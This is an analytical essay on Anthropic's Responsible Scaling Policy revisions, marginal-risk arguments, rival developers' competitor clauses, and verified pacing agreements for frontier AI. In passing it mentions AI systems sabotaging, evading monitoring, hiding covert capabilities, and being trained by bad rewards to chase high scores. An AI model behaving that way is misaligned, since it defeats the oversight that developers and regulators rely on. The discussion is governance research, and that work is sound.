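Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment limits absolute risk but doesn't give the limit as a number.

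Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies. For example, if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help in the defence, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover any other developer that had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation.

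These exceptions rest on different arguments. The 2023 exception required Anthropic's AI to be useful against the reckless party, which is close to requiring pre-emption. The 2024 exception required only that the added risk be small, even if the rival carried on as before. Anthropic didn't define "small", so nobody could have known in advance whether 4.5 points of added risk beside a rival's 10% would qualify.

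### Why Anthropic gave up the ceiling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced the ceiling with two sets of measures, those the company plans to take regardless of its competitors and those it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this division.

For misalignment, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to use regular Risk Reports to describe its systems' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but it gives no guarantee and says it cannot commit to following that standard unilaterally.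 The old ceiling is therefore now mainly a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

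Even with a reckless rival, pausing makes the world less safe only if carrying on would have reduced the danger from others by more than the danger it adds. With the earlier illustrative risks of 5% for the developer's system and 10% for the rival's, pausing leaves a total risk of 10%. Carrying on leaves a lower total only if the developer's research, example and lobbying cut the rival's risk by nearly half, to below about 5.3%.

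Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences its competitors. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform early legislation. But a company can publish a policy without deploying its most dangerous system. To support the collective-action argument, Anthropic would need evidence that its influence depends on staying at the frontier.

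Rivals were only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments were slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for any company to implement. Anthropic cites a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

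That last difficulty would exist even without rivals. If nobody can yet build the required safeguards, a fixed ceiling requires even a sole developer to stop, perhaps for years. The company considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Competitors add a reason to think that a long stop might not make the world safer.

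### When Anthropic may argue from marginal risk

By "marginal risk analysis" Anthropic means arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower once one keeps in mind the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. It has to make additional disclosures if it concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by a marginal argument. It must then describe:

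- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it too. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose the company's directors.

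These rules address one problem with marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The twentieth developer in the earlier example, whose system adds only 1.9 percentage points, would also have to disclose its system's 5% absolute risk. But the rules don't limit either figure.

The approval rule requires the board and the trust only when a marginal argument plays a "major" part in the decision. If the argument plays a smaller part, the company must still make the disclosures. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so would have a large say in whether approval by that officer and the chief executive is enough. The board and the trust receive every report after approval and could object.

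A deeper difficulty is that "unavoidably" sets the baseline at a world where rivals' risk stays the same whatever Anthropic does, while the collective-action argument assumes that Anthropic can change that risk. A report could therefore treat rivals' risk as fixed when calculating how little risk Anthropic adds, but as open to influence when listing the benefits of continuing. Comparing the total risk under each choice, with the same assumptions about rivals throughout, would avoid this inconsistency.

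### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
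| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

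The first row is close to the single developer's problem. In the second row, rivals exist but their systems are presumably safe. Maxmin therefore favours holding back in both cases. Anthropic doesn't present the appendix as an application of maxmin, but it has promised to delay in cases where that rule gives a clear answer.

None of the scenarios covers a reckless rival whose model is comparable to Anthropic's or ahead of it, the case where maxmin produced a tie. Anthropic then has no lead to use up and no group of careful competitors to match. One competitor that can't make a strong case for its model's safety is enough to create this situation, because the evidence has to cover all competitors.

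Anthropic keeps the right to pause where the appendix does not require it, and says it would strongly consider doing so to improve safety. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company added this point in April after readers asked for clearer wording, and regards it as true of version 3.0 all along. This freedom is valuable, but competitors can't plan around it as they could around a promise to pause.

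The open case may also be the most common one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei estimates leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Anthropic will therefore rarely have clear evidence of a long lead. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Its two promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so without that evidence neither promise binds it to wait.

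Even when the first promise applies, a short lead limits how long Anthropic must wait. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed a year to make its safety argument, it could go ahead after about three months with most of the work undone, unless the competitors catching up were careful.

### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities were improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration was likely.

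Even this definition depends on a choice of baseline. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold. In a hypothetical case where progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI keeps it at the old rate of ninefold, AI has doubled the rate that would otherwise have occurred. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic settled this in July 2026, reasoning that AI that only offsets a slowdown needn't lead to runaway acceleration.

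On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

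The judgement was close. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and it thought the threshold might plausibly have been crossed by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders can't judge the forecasts behind the November decision in the same way, because Anthropic has not made some of them public.

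The competitor scenarios apply once Anthropic has a highly capable model or will "imminently" develop one, but the filing gives no date for the future models it mentions, so it is unclear whether the scenarios apply yet. If such a model is close, Anthropic would need to decide which scenario it is in. Other American companies are at most a few months behind, so the promise that depends on a clear lead probably doesn't bind Anthropic. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them.

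### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added a provision on competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might lower its own requirements. It set four conditions:

- It would first rigorously confirm that the situation had actually arisen.
- It would judge that lowering the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
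- It would publicly acknowledge the change.
- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The baseline is a world that already contains the rival's system. Because OpenAI must confirm what has happened, two companies with this clause could not both lower their safeguards just because each predicted that the other would. One careless release could still start the race to the bottom described earlier, because the last condition only requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless developer. The condition about overall risk guards against this, but how strongly depends on what counts as "meaningfully". Like other marginal comparisons, the clause makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment.

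### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European Union

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contained a looser version of the same idea. The company argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them, so its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. For example, protecting one company's model from theft achieves little if thieves can take an equally dangerous one from a competitor. But Google DeepMind listed no conditions like OpenAI's, which makes it harder to tell which departures from the protocols a careless rival would justify.

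Meta built the comparison into its thresholds. Its framework, also from February 2025, treated a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. A model can't uniquely enable something that an existing model already makes possible. If a reckless competitor had already released a model that enabled one of these scenarios, Meta's own model might never reach the threshold, so Meta wouldn't need to invoke an exception. If a careful competitor had an equally capable model but kept it away from dangerous users, Meta's model could still reach the threshold.

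The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much closer to a fixed limit on risk. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They can save some effort by showing that a new model is at least as safe as a reference model, which might be a careful competitor's. But the signatory needs enough information about the reference model and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which should rule out a reckless competitor's model.

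Consider a company with a highly capable system that it can't yet show to be safe. The main provisions then have roughly these consequences:

| Policy | Reckless rival at parity | Careful rivals at parity | All rivals far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Hold back, except in an extreme emergency | Hold back | Hold back |
| Anthropic, 2024 | May lower its safeguards | Hold back | Hold back |
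| Anthropic, 2026 | No promise to delay | Delay until it matches their safety | Delay until it can show safety or the lead ends |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its safeguards once the rival has released its system | Hold back | Hold back |
| EU code, 2025 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The policies differ most in the column for reckless rivals. In the column for distant rivals, Anthropic's current policy is the only one whose duty to wait expires.

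### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Nathan Calvin, whose other complaints about Anthropic appeared earlier, also accuses it of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi, Amodei responded to Calvin's complaints with a list of Anthropic's decisions, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and supporting export controls. thezvi agrees that these decisions required substantial sacrifices from the company. They are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives things up for safety, but Calvin's complaint is about what the company has committed to do when safety would require giving up more.

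Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He expects some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that the commitments could easily have seemed firmer than they were.

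The 2024 exception supports Karnofsky's point about the wording. It doesn't fully answer the charge, because a company that publicly promises to deploy only if risks are acceptable benefits when people believe it will keep that promise. The new commitments can also change. Anthropic published five versions of its third policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the board can alter the competitor scenarios after consulting the trust. A rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has to allow for that possibility.

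In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund take a more favourable view of the change. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't honour. They also think Risk Reports that assess both overall and marginal risk are useful, because Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. But they worry that other companies will use the update to justify weakening their own policies.

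I find the argument from honesty persuasive as far as it goes.

A promise that competitors expect a company to drop gives them little reason to hold back. But a weaker promise reassures them only about the cases it covers, and it doesn't cover the rival they are most likely to fear.

Amodei's latest delay shows that a company can restrain itself without a binding promise. Mathur reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leaders are often only months apart. The delay is a real setback for Anthropic, though a much smaller one than the open-ended pause that the old ceiling could have required.

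Another worry about the new policy is that a marginal test gives people an incentive to find that the added risk is small. A company is tempted to conclude that it has passed any test, including a fixed ceiling, but a marginal test gives it more ways to do so because it also chooses which competitors to count and how dangerous to consider them. If Anthropic published the comparison without redacting the important parts, rivals could dispute it.

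### Have the Risk Reports relied on marginal risk?

The published arguments have relied mainly on absolute risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because the analysis was not rigorous enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the potential harm. All eight concern Anthropic's own models and precautions, so none would become more convincing if a competitor's system were more dangerous.

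The August report does discuss marginal risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises it for covering both the absolute risk and the risk that Anthropic adds given that everyone else exists. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic rated none of its four types of risk above "low". A company that believes its absolute risk is low has little need to justify a decision by arguing that others are worse.

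That belief is becoming harder to support. The same blogger notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic has promised a new report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. It will be the first since the company decided it had met its research threshold. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must submit it to at least one external reviewer, who will see it almost unredacted and can publicly disagree.

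## Does worst-case reasoning favour coordination?

Whether a developer deploys or holds back, the result can be catastrophic if a rival deploys a misaligned system. A third option is to seek an agreement under which both hold back. The worst case then depends on whether the rival could secretly break the agreement.

| Option | Floor if the agreement is certain to hold | Floor if the rival might deploy in secret |
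|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −100 | −100 |
| Refrain alone | −100 | −100 |
| Agree that both hold back | 0 | −100 |

If the agreement is certain to hold, nobody deploys and the outcome is 0 in every state, so maxmin favours the agreement. But if the rival might sign and then secretly deploy a misaligned system, the agreement's worst outcome is −100, the same as for the other two options.

A developer can't reach an agreement alone, because the rival has to accept. But making the offer has little downside, and if the rival refuses, the developer still has its original two options.

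### What verification has to achieve

Verification matters to maxmin because it can remove states from the list. As defined earlier, a rival's response is plausible if the developer can explain how and why the rival would carry it out. If inspectors can count the rival's chips, read its training records and talk to its staff, a secret deployment becomes much harder to explain.

The inspectors also have to find the system early enough for somebody to prevent its deployment. If they find it only after the rival has deployed it, worst-case reasoning must still consider the possibility that the rival cheats. Watching product launches would not be enough, since a company can deploy a system for work that customers never see.

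Under strict maxmin, partial success doesn't count. Inspections that would stop 99 attempts out of 100 leave the worst case at −100, the same as with no inspections. A developer that can put limits on the probabilities can compare the options more finely.

In the earlier example, the developer's system has at most a 20% chance of being misaligned and the rival's at most 40%. The worst-case risk of catastrophe is 26.4% if the developer deploys, which usually stops the rival from deploying, and 36% if it refrains alone. An agreement to refrain that cuts the rival's chance of deploying to 5% lowers the risk to 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Such an agreement is safer than deploying as long as it keeps the rival's chance of deploying below 66%, which is 0.264 divided by 0.4.

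That is a low threshold. Even if the rival is certain to cheat, the agreement is safer than deploying as long as inspectors have more than a 34% chance of stopping it. The example's assumptions also favour deploying. If the developer's deployment left the rival 50% likely to deploy instead of 20%, the risk from deploying would be 36%, and an agreement that restrained the rival at all would be safer.

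These figures count only catastrophes, but an agreement also postpones the benefits of aligned systems. With the payoffs from the six-state table and the probabilities taken at face value, the agreement has a better average result than deploying if the rival's chance of deploying is below about 51%. Larger benefits would lower that threshold. If all the benefits in the table were more than about three and a half times as large, deploying would have the better average result even against an agreement that cut the rival's chance of deploying to 5%.

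A developer outside the agreement can also cause the worst case. Suppose a third developer doesn't sign and has an independent 10% chance of deploying a misaligned system. The risk is then 11.8% under the agreement and 33.8% if the first developer deploys. The agreement is still much safer, but its worst case is −100 however well inspectors monitor the two developers that signed.

Finally, the rival might break the agreement. For the world, this is no worse than if the developer had refrained without an agreement, but it can be worse for the developer than racing. In RAND's coordination game, a country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates gets 0.8 instead of 2. Secrecy could also make the rival's system more dangerous, because outsiders couldn't test it. If a secretly deployed system were 80% likely to be misaligned, the agreement would be better than deploying only if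 the chance of cheating were below 33%.

### Accepting, agreeing or coercing

Writers on AI governance use the term "rival AI deployment problem" for a situation in which one party learns that another will probably soon be able to deploy advanced AI. The first party can accept the deployment, seek an agreement beforehand or try to coerce the other.

Accepting the risk from the rival means refraining alone, with a 36% risk of catastrophe in the example. Coercion ranges from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes, so it is mostly a choice for governments. It often delays a determined rival without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, destroyed Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Suppose sabotage halves the rival's chance of deploying to 45% but has a 10% chance of starting a war as bad as the other catastrophes. The total risk is then 26.2%,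 almost the same as the risk from deploying. Under maxmin, the worst case after this sabotage is still −100, and war is now another way to reach it.

Milder pressure may help bring about an agreement. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that stronger controls on chip exports would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China.

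A developer that fears being cheated can offer conditional restraint, a promise to hold back as long as specified rivals verifiably hold back too. Two developers will both hold back if each starts by holding back and deploys only once it has evidence that the other has deployed. Neither will stop, however, if each waits for proof that the other has already stopped.

It also matters which rivals a promise depends on. Suppose a promise takes effect only if ten rivals all hold back, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. All ten will hold back only about 11% of the time, so the promise will rarely bind anyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Anthropic's competitor scenarios are narrower because they count only competitors that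 have a highly capable model or soon will.

Conditional restraint also relies on the threat to resume deployment if the rival deploys. A developer that cares only about safety might have no reason to carry out that threat, because adding a second system that could be misaligned usually raises the risk. The threat is more believable from a developer that also wants customers, and it works better on a rival that is afraid of losing them.

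Rules that bind all developers don't require them to punish each other. Tan's liability and prize-sharing schemes would change developers' payoffs. A government could also forbid a dangerous deployment outright. The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If somebody notices the danger in time, such a law can rule out scenarios in which a domestic rival deploys a dangerous system, but not those in which a foreign rival does.

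### When both sides would rather call off the race

An agreement is possible only if both sides prefer it to racing. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that rough parity makes this more likely. Goldstein and Salib wrote it after DeepSeek's R1 had led many Americans to call for a faster race.

In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

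To illustrate why parity matters, suppose winning is worth 50, losing −100 and cancelling 0. A runner with chance *w* of winning expects 150*w* − 100, which is positive only if *w* is above two thirds. Evenly matched runners each expect −25, so both want to cancel. A runner with an 80% chance of winning expects 20 and will refuse to cancel, however much the other wants to. Goldstein and Salib add that a close race makes both victory and ruin likely, which gives a risk-averse country a further reason to avoid it.

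Maxmin's case for coordination doesn't depend on the rivals being evenly matched. A runner following maxmin would accept a reliable cancellation of the race even with a 99% chance of winning, because losing would still be possible. Goldstein and Salib's argument is therefore useful for persuading a country that decides by average outcomes, but only if that country isn't too far ahead.

They mainly worry that the winner would dominate the loser. Misalignment strengthens their case because it can harm the winner too. If there is a 20% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe worth −100 to both sides, racing is better than cancelling only for a runner with more than an 83% chance of winning.

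One objection is that an AI lead may have momentum, so that each step ahead is worth more than the last. A system that is 5% better might capture an extra 5% of world output, while one that is 10% better might capture an extra 20%. Goldstein and Salib reply that momentum gives a country a reason to race when it is already winning. Near a tie, the first steps ahead are worth the least, and the opponent can match them. This reply is weaker if one side can race in secret, because the other side won't know to respond.

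The United States and China are probably not at parity now, since China is several months behind. The leading American companies are closer to each other, but they have less reason to fear losing, because the loser of a commercial race risks bankruptcy rather than foreign domination.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint lab in which the United States and China would share control and tax revenue equally. The lab would need to stay at the frontier so that both countries got the most powerful systems at the same time. On the risk of secret racing, they point to New START, a nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia verified each other's arsenals until relations broke down over Ukraine. They also expect the most powerful AI systems to need large facilities that are hard to hide.

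Facilities may become easier to hide if developers learn to train capable models with less computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A joint lab would give both countries less reason to hurry, but it could itself deploy a misaligned system, so its worst case would still be −100 unless the countries also agreed on when to hold a system back.

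### Would the 2026 proposals reveal a secret deployment?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). This request does not itself remove any states of the world from a developer's list, though the tools could eventually do so.

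A September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) proposed a more immediate step, urging the leading labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify independently. This is close to the agreement option, though the labs would first have to settle what the third parties could inspect.

That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed an answer. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and he committed Anthropic to it unilaterally. Companies in democracies would coordinate next, followed by governments worldwide.

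*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would make such measures compulsory. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.

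Of the 2026 proposals, Amodei's would most limit what an American company can do unseen, because evaluators would be inside the company while a system was still in training. A public waiting period alone would reveal little, since the restricted work happens inside the company. The effect of Amodei's proposal depends largely on how much the evaluators can see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that evaluators are not getting the full access the labs promised, partly because the labs want to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have consequences, and thinks a company could easily game a required risk report.

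Anthropic's delay shows why outside access matters. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date for training the company's next model and won't see the day training starts. Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a competitor still can't safely base its own restraint on a pause it can't observe.

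The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September also encourages outside evaluation. But Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes the commitments that six companies signed that day as voluntary and nonbinding. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors with enough access could make the companies' conduct easier to see, but a company could still withdraw.

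Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" between governments. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027, so it doesn't constrain anyone yet.

### Agreeing on a limit that developers can measure

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman describe having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. In September, for example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position.

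They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training (lower is better). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the company's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. This is useful transparency about past models, but outsiders can't check figures that come from the company's internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a first limit, a verifier or a penalty.

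Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but objected that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. IT之家 reports the figures behind his objection, in which "loss" is the logarithm of perplexity and the capability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

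| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue high scores.

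A cap could still slow progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the most advanced closed models behave similarly, but if they do, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Developers could also game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably look weak on perplexity because it would predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit is worthwhile but not as good as other ways of pacing.

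Kaplan would add tests of finished models' abilities, including their ability to evade monitoring, and place outside auditors in the companies. The auditors probably matter more than which measure is used, because even a perfect test can't assess a model that a developer trains in secret and never submits.

### Who would the rules serve?

Many critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that the proposed auditors would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

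amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* worries that the Frontier Act would create a shortage of licensed assessors, so that new companies might run out of money while waiting for one. The bill limits this danger. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor for ongoing checks, and a government office would study the market for barriers each year.

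O'Callahan (2026) replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but sincere people can still support rules that favour their employers. Amodei's answer is more useful because he wants the rules to be compulsory and says nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Auditor capture is also a safety problem. If an auditor depends on one developer for its income, competitors have reason to doubt that it would report that developer's violations, so they can't rule out a secret deployment when they work out their worst case. Competitors would have more reason to trust the results if an agency chose the auditors and paid them from a common fund.

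Even a well-designed law might not pass soon. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. He suggests starting with measures popular in both parties, or attaching rules to bills that Congress has to pass.

### What if China doesn't take part?

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The Toda Peace Institute therefore argues that coordination among democracies is not enough, and calls for a United Nations process to design verification that can work between rivals with little trust in each other. Amodei also wants coordination with China but warns that compliance would be hard to verify. He welcomes the new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but only if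 the government with the problem reports it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to think the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement. It estimates that China's lag of 6 to 7 months would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't learn from American work. Limiting American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only delayed releases, Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might even widen.

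This strengthens the case for a limited delay, but not for an indefinite one. Delaying releases also does little about misalignment if the company uses the model internally in the meantime.

### The costs of delay

Delay can do harm even if every rival takes part. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, wants to go further and outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

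Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part.

The answer would distinguish two kinds of objection to coordination. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason to doubt that an agreement would hold, and better verification could reduce that doubt. The benefits of AI would be a reason to reject even an agreement that was certain to hold, but not for a developer that follows maxmin, because that rule ignores how good the best outcomes are. Such a developer could reject a reliable agreement only if it were confident enough in its own system to rule out every scenario in which that system is misaligned.
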